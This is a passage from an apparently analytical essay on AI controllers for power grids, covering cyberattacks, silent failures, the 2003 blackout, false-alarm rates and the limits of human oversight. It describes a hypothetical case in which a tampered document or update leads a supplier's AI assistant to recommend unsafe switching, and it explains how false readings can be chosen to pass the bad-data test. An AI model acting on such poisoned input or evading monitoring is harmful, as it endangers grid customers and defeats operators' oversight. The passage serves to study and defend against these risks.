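The attack on the Ukrainian grid in December 2015 is the best-known example involving control rooms. The attackers gained access to the computers of three distribution companies and used their control systems to open breakers at about 30 substations. The equipment in the field acted on commands from the control room, so the attackers did not need to compromise it separately. Around 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

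An attacker may not have to take over the controller. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid company that uses an AI assistant from an outside supplier. Someone tampers with a document or an update that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A hurried operator might accept it. If a controller acted by itself, no operator would have the chance to reject the action.

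NERC's *2025 ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) names security as one of five main areas of risk, and MRO's *2026 Regional Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers the central part of the North American grid, rates the threat from hostile states as high. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise companies to keep people involved in oversight and make sure equipment can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails.

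Few attacks on the North American grid's control systems have been reported. Miller's *Four Years In*, a consultant's article on NERC's annual figures, counts three attempted compromises in 2024. That number includes only attempts that companies noticed and had to report, and central AI controllers don't yet have wide authority over the grid. The count is therefore weak evidence about how many people would attack a controller that did.

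Thapa and colleagues recommend another way to limit the damage, called bounded deployment, in which a company restricts an AI system's permissions and connections and makes its actions reversible. For example, a separate device could stop a central controller from switching more than 20 feeders an hour without approval. If each feeder had 1,000 customers, an attacker could cut off at most 20,000 customers in the first hour. But the Chattanooga storm of 2012 hit 56 feeders, so the same limit would slow the controller in such a storm, when automatic restoration is most useful.

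### What a local controller can't see

The main objection to local control is that some problems involve several zones. On a meshed transmission grid, the power that overloads a line in one zone may come from generators several zones away. The controller in the overloaded zone can cut the output of its own wind farms, but a change elsewhere might solve the problem at much lower cost. It also can't assess N-1 security by itself, because the critical failure may be outside its zone.

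The Iberian blackout involved both local and wide-area problems. A controller at one substation could have connected a shunt reactor when the voltage rose, but it could not have chosen how to respond to power swings across Europe. That response also raised the voltage, so only someone who could see both problems could have weighed one against the other.

On distribution networks, a local controller often needs only one or two pieces of information from neighbouring parts of the network. In the four-section feeder described earlier, the controller at switch D has to check whether the neighbouring line has room for another 2 or 4 megawatts, and a message from that line's controller would be enough. In a storm, though, several feeders may need the same line's spare capacity at once, and there has to be a way to decide which of them gets it.

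### When controllers work against each other

Local controllers can also make a problem worse when each tries to correct all of it. Suppose the voltage is 2% too high, and two controllers measure it and each make a change that would lower it by 2%. The voltage falls by 4% and ends up 2% too low. Both then raise it, and it returns to 2% too high. With three controllers, the first response leaves the voltage 4% too low, and each swing is larger than the last.

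In general, if n controllers respond together and each corrects a fraction g of the error, the next error is:

new error = (1 − ng) × old error

The error shrinks only if ng is less than 2, so ten controllers must each correct less than a fifth of the error they measure. Engineers can meet this condition by setting each controller to make small corrections, or by giving the controllers different delays so that one acts first and the others wait. Someone still has to coordinate these choices, and a setting that was safe with ten controllers may be unsafe after the company installs another ten. Controllers that learn from experience are harder to coordinate, because their behaviour can change without anybody altering a setting.

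Germany had a related problem with solar panels. Older rules required small solar systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This did no harm while there were few of them. Once there were hundreds of thousands, a modest rise in frequency could have disconnected many gigawatts of generation at once and caused a blackout, even with every system following its rule correctly. A 2012 regulation therefore required a large programme to change the systems' settings. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov warn of the same kind of risk from decentralised AI.

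A central controller avoids much of this because it calculates all the changes together. It can still conflict with devices outside its control, such as the protection equipment that disconnected generators in Spain.

### Whether many small targets are safer

More controllers also give an attacker more places to start. If each of 10,000 local controllers has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, at least one almost certainly will be, and the expected number is 10. A central controller with the same 0.1% chance would probably go centuries without being compromised, but a successful attack on it would affect every customer. On these figures, the expected share of the grid under an attacker's control is the same in both cases.

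Each local controller is probably more likely to be compromised than a central one, because a company can afford guards, specialists and constant monitoring for one control centre but not for thousands of roadside cabinets. Local controllers still make a region-wide blackout less likely, provided that an attacker who gets into one can't use it to reach the others. A shared password, supplier or update server would remove that protection.

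Frost and Nieße (2026), in *Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints*, compared central and distributed ways of handling a compromised software agent. They simulated a neighbourhood in which agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and plan together how to use the local power. One compromised agent sends false power values to the others. A neural network trained on normal behaviour tries to detect this, and a controller then excludes the agent.

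For detection, the researchers drew on their earlier tests of a single central monitor, a separate monitor for each agent, and monitors for groups of agents. To be reliable, all of them needed to read the values in the messages. Seeing only who sent a message and when, or how busy the network was, was not enough. With the message values, the separate monitors did best, probably because each had to learn the behaviour of only one agent. Monitoring agents in groups brought no improvement.

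Once a compromised agent has been detected, a central controller can respond better than a local one. It can send every agent a new communication plan that excludes the compromised one, and reassign that agent's work to another. A local controller can warn its neighbours but often has too little information to reassign the work. Frost and Nieße therefore favour a layered design, with local monitors that read the messages and a central monitor that watches overall patterns.

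In the test with the central controller, the agents took a normal amount of time to reach a plan before the attack, during it and after the controller responded. A supervisor who checked only whether the agents were finishing on time would not have noticed the attack.

The study simulated one neighbourhood with one compromised agent, so it can't show which design would be safer for a national grid. But it is evidence against relying entirely on local or central control, because local monitors were better at finding the false data and a central controller was better placed to repair the damage.

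### Local control and the missing operator

In a layered design, local controllers would handle fast problems within their zones, such as high voltage, and a central controller would handle congestion between zones. The central controller would coordinate the zones while communications worked, and local rules would take over when communications failed. The company could then prepare for a few hours of failure without losing the benefits of a system-wide view for the rest of the year. This seems better than purely local or purely central control, although the central system would still need protection and the company would have to test the fallback as carefully as normal operation.

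Using many local controllers does not put an operator back into routine decisions. The autonomous energy grids programme excludes people from those decisions as fully as any central proposal does, and a zone controller that cuts a wind farm's output in seconds does so without human approval. Local control limits how much of the grid one bad decision can affect, but it does not give anyone a better chance to notice or stop that decision.

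Using many local controllers may make supervision harder. An operator of one central controller has one log to read and one system to switch off. With 1,000 local controllers, the operator would need software to collect the logs and select the ones worth reading. Actions that each look sensible within their own zone may also be harmful when combined. People who object to central AI because it concentrates power have good reason to prefer local controllers, but those who object because nobody approves the decisions would have the same objection to a thousand small controllers.

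## Who notices when the controller itself is wrong

A person or a program has to notice a bad decision before anyone can stop or reverse it. Advocates of automation say that software can do this. A monitoring program can check every few seconds that the controller is running, that its measurements are fresh and that its results obey the laws of physics. Critics answer that when one system both watches the grid and acts on it, the same error can cause a wrong action and hide the evidence of it.

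For example, a controller orders a switch to open to isolate a damaged section. The motor turns, but a broken linkage leaves the contacts closed. If the position sensor is on the motor, it reports the switch as open. The controller then restores supply onto the fault, and its log records every step as successful.

### Failures that are easy and hard to notice

In a silent failure, a system keeps running and looks healthy while its output is wrong or missing. Some other controller failures are much easier to notice.

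| Failure | What the control room sees | Does it announce itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Screens freeze or go blank | Usually, if another device expects a regular signal |
| Stale data | Plausible numbers that have stopped changing | Only if software checks the time of each reading |
| Faulty sensor | One reading that disagrees with the others | Usually, if other sensors overlap with it |
| Missed fault | Nothing | No, until customers call or another device reacts |
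| False alarm | A report of a fault that isn't there | Yes, but perhaps only after the controller has acted |
| Model outside the conditions it was trained for | Normal-looking answers | No |

North American control centres lose some of their software to crashes about once a week. A missed fault can last much longer than a crash. If a live wire falls on dry sand and draws little current, customers may keep their power, and a passer-by may be the first to notice.

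A model in unfamiliar conditions still produces an answer, often with high confidence. *Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) warns that neural networks can't yet produce reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, which weakens any plan to pass doubtful cases to an operator.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. One direct cause was the loss of alarms at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The Register (2004) called this a "silent failure". The official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *August 14th Blackout*, also describes problems at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw the grids of FirstEnergy and other companies.

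| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a result outside its error limits, because its model shows a disconnected line as in service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model and obtained good results, but has forgotten to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring company, phones about a shared line that tripped and reclosed at 14:27 |
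| 14:41 | The server running FirstEnergy's alarm software fails, followed by its backup at 14:54 |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and goes out of service |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more 345-kilovolt lines touch trees and go out of service |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the computers aren't updating |
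| 16:04 | MISO's tools are back in full automatic operation |
| 16:06 | Another 345-kilovolt line trips, and the blackout spreads out of control |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP. FirstEnergy's operators could have looked through these readings screen by screen, but they didn't know they needed to.

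When the main server failed, the alarm program moved to the backup as designed, but it was still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the operators. After the restart, the diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the technicians thought they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving.

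Other signs were visible in the room. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took 59 seconds. Chart recorders kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and the inquiry found no indication that any operator noticed.

Several people outside the control room did notice signs of trouble. AEP phoned again at 15:19, after a relay at its end of the shared line had confirmed the trip. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarm. AEP then dismissed its relay data as a "fluke". From 15:35, a power station, another FirstEnergy control centre and the Perry nuclear plant reported disturbances. By then the operators suspected a problem, but they thought it was on somebody else's system.

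They discounted the calls because they took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. They also had no wall map board, which might have shown the missing lines. MISO received data on the first lost line, but its screens showed only that some breakers had changed position, and its operators did not connect this with the loss of a line. Automatic runs of MISO's state estimator were off until about 14:40. The estimator then failed to find a solution because its model still showed a line in southern Ohio as in service, though the line had tripped at 14:02. When an engineer asked about that line at 15:09, a MISO operator mistakenly said it was working.

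FirstEnergy's alarms had been out for 88 minutes when an operator reported the problem at 15:42. For the first 51 of those minutes, the grid could still have survived the loss of any single component that the inquiry tested. FirstEnergy had no program to detect stalled alarms. A simple one would have given the operators those 51 minutes to arrange another way of watching the grid. Advocates of automatic monitoring can reasonably point out that it would have worked better than the people did.

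Critics can point out that the useful clues came from AEP and the power stations, which had their own instruments and staff. If one controller had run the whole region, there might have been nobody outside it to provide those clues.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blamed the decisions of people and organisations and rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a binding standard that US regulators approved in 2016, now requires organisations such as MISO to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails. These organisations must also set criteria for the quality of their data and analysis, and show operators when quality is poor. A companion standard covers companies such as FirstEnergy.

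The standard doesn't specify how the monitor has to work. A monitor that checked only whether the alarm program was running would have missed the failure, as FirstEnergy's diagnostics did at 15:08. A better one would send a test event through the whole system every minute and check that an alarm appeared on the operator's screen.

### The check inside state estimation

MISO's first problem that day was easy to see because the 12:15 state estimation result failed the built-in test for bad data. The test could not reveal the problem after 13:07 because the software wasn't running and there were no results to check.

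The test compares each measurement with the value that the estimated state of the grid implies. Let z be a measurement, h the value expected from the estimate, and σ² the meter's error variance, which is larger for less accurate meters. The software adds up the squared differences:

J = sum of (z − h)² ÷ σ²

If J is above a threshold, at least one measurement or part of the model is probably wrong. The threshold depends on how many measurements there are beyond the minimum needed to calculate the grid's state.

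Suppose that one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40. Each has a meter with a typical error of 2 megawatts, so σ² is 4. Two readings are enough to work out all three flows, which leaves one spare. Now the first meter goes wrong and reads 110. The flows that best fit the three readings are 106.7 in and 63.3 and 43.3 out, each about 3.3 away from its reading, so:

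J = 3 × 3.33² ÷ 4 ≈ 8.3

With one spare measurement, ordinary meter errors push J above 6.6 only about one time in 100, so the software raises a warning. It can't identify the faulty meter, because all three readings are equally far from the estimate. Doing so would take more measurements.

If a technician had set all three meters to read 10% too high, they would show 110, 66 and 44. These readings balance, so J is zero and the estimate passes, even though every estimated flow is wrong. In general, a set of errors passes this test whenever some possible state of the grid would have produced the same readings. An attacker who knew the network model could choose false readings that met this condition.

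An estimator that runs every five minutes performs 288 tests a day. If ordinary errors exceed its threshold one time in 100, it would give about three false warnings a day. A higher threshold would reduce these but let larger errors through.

The test is good at finding a single broken meter or an outdated model, but it does poorly when several errors have the same cause. A controller that relied on it to check its own measurements would still need readings from another source.

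### Relays that fail only when needed

Some errors have no effect until the equipment has to act. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (Barnes, Mate and Tabarez, 2021) describes relays with a defect or wrong setting that, when a fault occurs nearby, makes them disconnect equipment that should have stayed in service. In southern Idaho in 1995, a relay wrongly disconnected a line because of a fault on a parallel line. A third line then overloaded and tripped, and customers using several gigawatts lost power.

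Digital relays test themselves, but they can't check their measuring inputs, their output contacts or whether their settings are right. Maintenance can find such errors, but it can also introduce them when a technician fails to restore the original settings. MISO's analyst made the same kind of mistake when he left the automatic runs off.

Engineers can design out some hidden failures. In one scheme that Barnes and colleagues describe, the relays at the two ends of a line normally send no signal. When one detects a fault outside the line, it signals the other not to trip. If the link between them is broken, nobody finds out until such a fault occurs and the line trips needlessly. In another scheme, the relays exchange a tone constantly, so a break in the link shows up immediately.

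An AI controller could use the second approach and send regular reports even when it found nothing. The control room would then treat a missing report as a failure. This would reveal a crash or a broken link, but not a controller that missed a fault and kept reporting "no fault" on schedule.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a detector with an impressive test score can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because faults are rare. Suppose a detector makes a million checks a day, and ten of them coincide with real faults. It detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. On an average day:

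- true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the alarms are true. To raise that to 90%, false alarms would have to fall to 1.1 a day, or about one in every million checks.

| False alarms per check | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

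A million checks a day is only about 12 a second. A detector that examined a new 20-millisecond window fifty times a second would make 4.3 million checks a day. The example's false-alarm rate is also realistic for research, since Oelhaf and colleagues allowed their detectors about the same rate.

Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only once in a billion checks, and the detector would still catch about 97% of faults. But a large motor starting up or a failing sensor can disturb many consecutive windows, so the real improvement would be smaller.

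A controller that acted on every alarm in the first row of the table would switch equipment needlessly about 1,000 times a day. FLISR systems avoid this by waiting for a relay to lock the breaker open, which confirms that something happened. A controller that kept this rule could tolerate a much higher false-alarm rate.

The rule doesn't help with faults that relays often miss, such as a live wire on dry ground. For these faults, the controller would have to act on its own detection or have a person check. Idaho National Laboratory expects that tuning and human review can limit unnecessary crew visits. At three minutes each, reviewing the example's 1,000 alarms a day would take 50 hours of work daily, so review alone would not be enough.

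### Grids with many inverters

Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. A conventional generator can feed several times its normal current into a short circuit, but an inverter usually limits its current to slightly more than normal to protect its electronics. A detector trained to identify faults by a surge of current may therefore miss a fault fed mainly by inverters.

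Idaho National Laboratory reports that AI fault detectors have reached high accuracy in studies, but that their robustness can vary significantly with the share of inverters, the mix of sensors and the quality of the data. The laboratory still regards grids dominated by inverters as a subject for research. A model trained for an area without generation may need retraining if someone later adds solar panels there.

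Gazos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a review of research on microgrids, small networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run on their own. They say an AI detector can deal only with the kinds of faults in its training data. Each time a power source joins or leaves the microgrid, the company has to retrain the model, which may introduce new errors.

They also warn about linking several trained models. For example, a load forecast may feed a program that decides which batteries to use. If the forecast becomes less accurate after many households buy electric cars, the second program may make poor decisions even though neither program has crashed.

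Neither source measures how many faults a model misses after such a change, so they don't show how large the weakness is. Conventional relays can also perform poorly when fault currents are low. A useful test would train a detector on a simulated conventional grid, replace half of the generators with inverters, and compare the detector's errors before and after retraining with those of a properly set relay.

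A monitor could at least warn that conditions had changed. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes a standard, ISO 21448, under which developers should define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it leaves them and switch it to a safe fallback. A grid company could compare the current load, network layout and share of inverters with the ranges in the training data. This comparison would catch a new extreme more easily than an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. The survey still lists weak monitoring during operation and the lack of safety guarantees under changed conditions as gaps in the field.

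### A monitor with its own sensors

In chemical plants, engineers estimate how often a set of safeguards will all fail by multiplying their individual failure rates. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) gives typical failure rates of 1 in 100 for a control loop and 1 in 10 for an operator responding to an alarm. If the two are independent, both fail 1 time in 1,000.

If 20% of the control loop's failures come from a sensor that also feeds the alarm, the operator gets no warning in those cases. The combined failure rate is then 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 2.8 in 1,000, nearly three times the rate without the shared sensor.

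Barnes and colleagues make the same point about relays. A supervisory system that uses the same voltage or current transducers as a relay may be unable to detect a fault in those transducers. A full second set of sensors would be expensive, but companies already have some independent measurements. For example, after a controller restores supply to a street, a monitor could check whether the customers' smart meters have power again. This check would have exposed many wrong restorations in which the controller's log showed nothing wrong.

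Independent designs can also introduce errors. Some companies install relays from two manufacturers so that the two are less likely to fail together. Barnes and colleagues report that the trend is towards identical relays, because two designs mean more work on settings and more chances to get one wrong. Two differently written controllers could create the same problem, so a company would need to test whether the second design removed more errors than it added.

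The company also has to decide what happens when the two devices disagree. Suppose each device wrongly disconnects healthy equipment in 1% of the cases where it should do nothing, and misses 1% of real faults. If both must agree before equipment is disconnected, wrong disconnections fall to 0.01% but missed faults rise to about 2%. With three devices and a majority vote, both rates fall to about 0.03%. These figures assume that the devices' errors are independent.

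### Trial runs and planted faults

A company can run a controller in parallel with its existing system, without giving it any authority, and record what it would have done. This quickly measures false alarms. At a million checks a day, three days without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in a million checks, at least in the conditions of those days.

Measuring missed faults takes longer. To show that the miss rate was below 1%, the company would need about 300 real faults with no misses. At ten faults a day, that would take a month. The company would also need another way to find the faults that the controller missed. Parallel running also can't show how the grid would have responded to the controller's own actions.

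Engineers can fill part of this gap by inserting recordings of known faults into the controller's data and checking that it detects them. A separate device blocks any switching commands that result. Engineers can include rare faults and repeat the test after every update. Recordings inserted downstream of the sensors don't test the sensors themselves. The blocking device could also stop the response to a real fault if somebody forgot to remove it, so the tests should end automatically.

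### Limits and fallback

Limits on permitted actions are useful because they don't require anyone to detect the error first. A separate device could block the controller from closing a switch onto a section where a fault indicator has registered fault current, whatever the controller has calculated. Such a rule stops only the errors that engineers anticipated, but it works equally well whether the cause is a bad sensor, a bad model or an attacker.

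Many companies would want the controller to hand over to simple rules when something goes wrong. A silent failure won't trigger that handover, so the fallback depends on a monitor that can detect such failures. The 2003 blackout showed the danger of moving a failed program to a backup along with its faulty state, so the fallback should start from fresh measurements and run different, simpler software.

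It should also be running already. FirstEnergy's technicians discussed a full restart of the control system with operators after 15:42. They decided against it because the grid was precarious and the operators would have had even fewer tools during the restart.

Gazos and colleagues think a central AI controller for fault detection in microgrids would need simpler and faster local devices as a counterweight. They add that these devices make the system more complex by increasing the number of interactions in it. The added complexity seems worth accepting for protection against short circuits, which relays already provide. It is less clear whether it is worth accepting for tasks such as rerouting power across a region, because no simple local rule can handle them.

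### Publishing the errors

The performance of these safeguards could be measured the way it is for protective relays. North American companies report each misoperation, when a relay system fails to operate, operates too slowly or operates when it shouldn't. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counts 133 in its region in 2024, down from 277 in 2016. A committee reviews the reports every quarter and compares their causes. Even so, 17% of the cases were categorized as "unknown" or "other", and ReliabilityFirst warns that the unexplained ones are likely to recur because nobody found the underlying problem.

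The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by all operations. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*, which covers the western grid, reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% in the central region in 2024. The detector with 1,000 false alarms a day would have a rate of about 99% if it acted on all of them.

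These errors matter even though relays are a mature technology. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events NERC recorded in 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common type of misoperation. This is partly deliberate, since engineers generally prefer a relay that trips too readily to one that leaves a fault connected. A company would have to make the same choice for an AI controller and state it openly.

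Overall rates don't explain why individual errors happen, so a NERC working group planned to publish its first annual in-depth report on relay misoperations by the end of 2026, according to a NERC progress update (2026).

Companies that use AI controllers could report wrong, late and missed actions in the same way, with separate figures for storms and for periods when inverters supplied most of the power. They should also record who or what noticed each error and how long that took. If automatic monitors found nearly all errors within a minute or so, including those caused by sensors they share with the controller, advocates of automation without operators would have a strong case. If customers, repair crews or neighbouring control rooms often noticed first, companies would need to keep people watching the grid with their own instruments.

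## Whether people can supervise a grid they no longer operate

Keeping people in the control room protects the grid only if they can still tell what is wrong and do something about it. Advocates of automation expect this to become easier, because operators who no longer have to restore supply after every fallen tree will have time to follow the weather, study the next day's risks and concentrate on real emergencies. Critics expect it to become harder, because operators learn the network and stay in practice by handling these routine faults. Both could be right, since automation can reduce operators' workload immediately but weaken their skills over several years.

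Operators' workload is very uneven. Burnham and colleagues used logs from Green Mountain Power in Vermont to measure how much of the grid's activity was automatic over 31 days. For about five days the grid ran largely automatically. Then a snowstorm arrived, and control alternated between software and people as operators worked to restore supply. Advocates of AI controllers would point to the storm, when operators needed help, while critics would point to the five quiet days before it.

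### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the critics' case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and so automates every task that engineers can specify. This leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

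Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator makes a few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. A once-experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The operator also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to step in.

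People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a system behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through years of manual work, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs an up-to-date picture of the system. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once can't prepare this way.

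Watching the screens doesn't solve this, because vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. The company therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, which nobody did in Ohio in 2003. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

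The last step in Bainbridge's argument is that the operator can't check the computer's decisions in real time, because a company installs the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

This argument applies only partly to the grid, because fine manual control matters less to someone who opens switches than to someone who steers a chemical process by hand. Its steps about knowledge, attention and an up-to-date picture of the system apply more directly.

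### From 200 faults a year to two

An operator might once have handled 200 faults a year, or roughly one every two days. If software now resolves 198 of them, the operator is left with the two it couldn't solve, perhaps a double fault in a storm with a failed sensor.

If each of the 198 faults took 20 minutes, the software frees 66 hours a year, or about 4% of a working year, so the operator gains little time on an average day. The gain comes on the few evenings when thirty faults occur together and the operator most needs the time.

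The loss of practice is much larger. Burnham and colleagues interviewed 13 operators, three managers and a personnel executive, and concluded that an expert typically has seven to nine years of control-room experience. At the old rate of 200 faults a year, an operator would see 1,600 in eight years, but at two a year it would take 800 years to see as many.

The operator still faces about two hard cases a year, as before automation, but no longer handles the hundred or so ordinary faults that used to come between them. Those faults were a chance to learn which lines run close to their limits and how long crews take to reach a remote switch. Experiments are needed to show how much this knowledge helps in a hard case.

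### What the experiments measured

In 1995 the human-factors researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people take over when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system at different levels of automation, and then had to continue without it. Poorer understanding of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control lost less of that understanding. The researchers thought the loss was mainly due to the shift from working through the problem to passively receiving an answer. This supports Bainbridge's point about awareness, but a short laboratory task can't show what happens to skill over years.

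The Vermont study did use grid operators, though only six, and the software's plans did not clearly speed up their work. Burnham and colleagues expected the operators to lose awareness when the software offered a plan, and they took many operators' rush towards a solution as a sign of this. That is weak evidence, because the operators were told to restore supply as safely and efficiently as possible, and nobody measured awareness directly.

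The most consistently fast participant was a novice. The slowest, an expert, checked every suggestion carefully but also struggled with the unfamiliar software, so the cause of the delay is unclear. The operator who accepted a plan meant for a different outage appears to have been one of the three the researchers rated as experts. Expertise didn't prevent automation bias in that run, although the operator didn't know that part of the network well.

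All six runs took place within four days in the summer of 2016, at a company that had not yet adopted the software. The study therefore shows how operators with manual experience respond to new automation, but not how someone would perform after ten years of supervising or without ever having done the work by hand.

Burnham and colleagues also found that operators did the steps in very different orders, and suggested more uniform training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, however, treats such variation as an asset that safety depends on. Some of the variation in Vermont was plainly risky, such as opening and closing switches to find the fault by trial. But a supervisor who can only follow a procedure adds little to a controller that already follows one. Bainbridge made a similar point about training operators to obey instructions and then relying on them for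 intelligence.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot test of a neural network that recommends how to keep the grid within its limits if a component fails. The pilot, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, had one participant. The researchers used questionnaires on trust and workload, and recorded the variation in time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises. They also measured how long each solution took, how much it changed the grid and how far the grid was outside its limits. One person can't show how operators in general respond, but a larger study could reuse these measures.

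More recently, Koster observed operators at work in TenneT's control room. These operators still made the decisions themselves, so the visit did not test whether they could take over from a system that had been making decisions for them.

Studies of other jobs help explain why people stop checking. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning the system's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

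A grid operator would have even less reason to check everything. If one restoration plan in 1,000 is bad and a review takes three minutes, the operator spends 50 hours on reviews for every bad plan. If the operator catches only half of the bad plans, each catch takes 100 hours. That time might do more good elsewhere, so an operator who gradually stops looking carefully isn't necessarily lazy.

### Four conditions on a night shift

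Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively:

- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive.
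- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

A supervisor may have a stop button, but a central controller that restores supply by itself finishes its switching in a few seconds. Sterz and colleagues would call a button that comes too late a pseudo-option. In the four-section feeder described earlier, the controller could pause after isolating the damaged section, which would leave customers without power but do no further harm. The company can therefore give the supervisor real control over the switching, but each outage would last longer. The supervisor has more control over slower decisions, such as changing the controller to approval mode before a storm.

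A lack of real choice may weaken the supervisor in other ways. The experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and less connected to the drone crash that followed. This finding is about perceptions and doesn't show that they would have performed worse.

Knowledge is harder to provide. Sterz and colleagues require only enough to recognise the risk and respond to it. The controller's log may not give the supervisor even that much, because it can record a stuck switch as open. Independent readings would help, but after four quiet hours the supervisor would still need time to understand them. If that takes the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's manual operators allowed themselves, the switching will finish long before the supervisor is ready to respond.

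The supervisor probably fails the self-control condition through no fault of their own. Bainbridge cites evidence that people can pay close attention to an uneventful screen for only about half an hour, far less than an eight-hour shift. Lack of sleep makes this worse. Hiring more conscientious people might help a little.

Most supervisors presumably want to prevent harm, but a company can weaken that intention. If supervisors must file a report when they override the controller but not when they accept its decision, they may let a doubtful action pass. A bonus for short outages could have the same effect. Boredom can instead lead people to take over from the automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

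On these conditions, even a willing supervisor can't effectively oversee switching that takes seconds. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs as they occur, from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over longer periods and then change it. Systemic oversight may still work, because an engineer who reviews last month's switching during the day has time to gather evidence, can stay alert and can alter the controller's settings. The researchers also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

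### How much time there was on 28 April 2025

Investigators have timed the Iberian blackout closely, which makes it possible to see when a person could still have acted. The blackout involved human operators and conventional automatic equipment, so it isn't evidence that AI controllers fail. The times and figures below come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the briefing by ENTSO-E's expert panel. The claims about what operators still had time to do are inferences from those sources.

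| Time | What happened | Automatic equipment | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | Voltage varied more from about 9:00, with the first significant swings at 10:30 | Many wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage | Switched reactors by hand, and had hours to study the problem |
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power swung between parts of the grid | Stabilisers on generators damped the swings too little | Cut exports, switched lines and disconnected some reactors while voltage was low |
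| 12:22–12:32 | The swings ended and voltage settled below 420 kilovolts | No major disconnections | Had about ten minutes to reconnect reactors |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts and voltage rose | Some small solar systems disconnected | Had time for one prepared command at best |
| 12:32:57–12:33:18 | Voltage rose further with each loss | Protection disconnected 355, 727 and then 928 megawatts | Could do nothing useful |
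| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with Europe | Load shedding ran, and the links to Morocco and France disconnected | Could do nothing useful |
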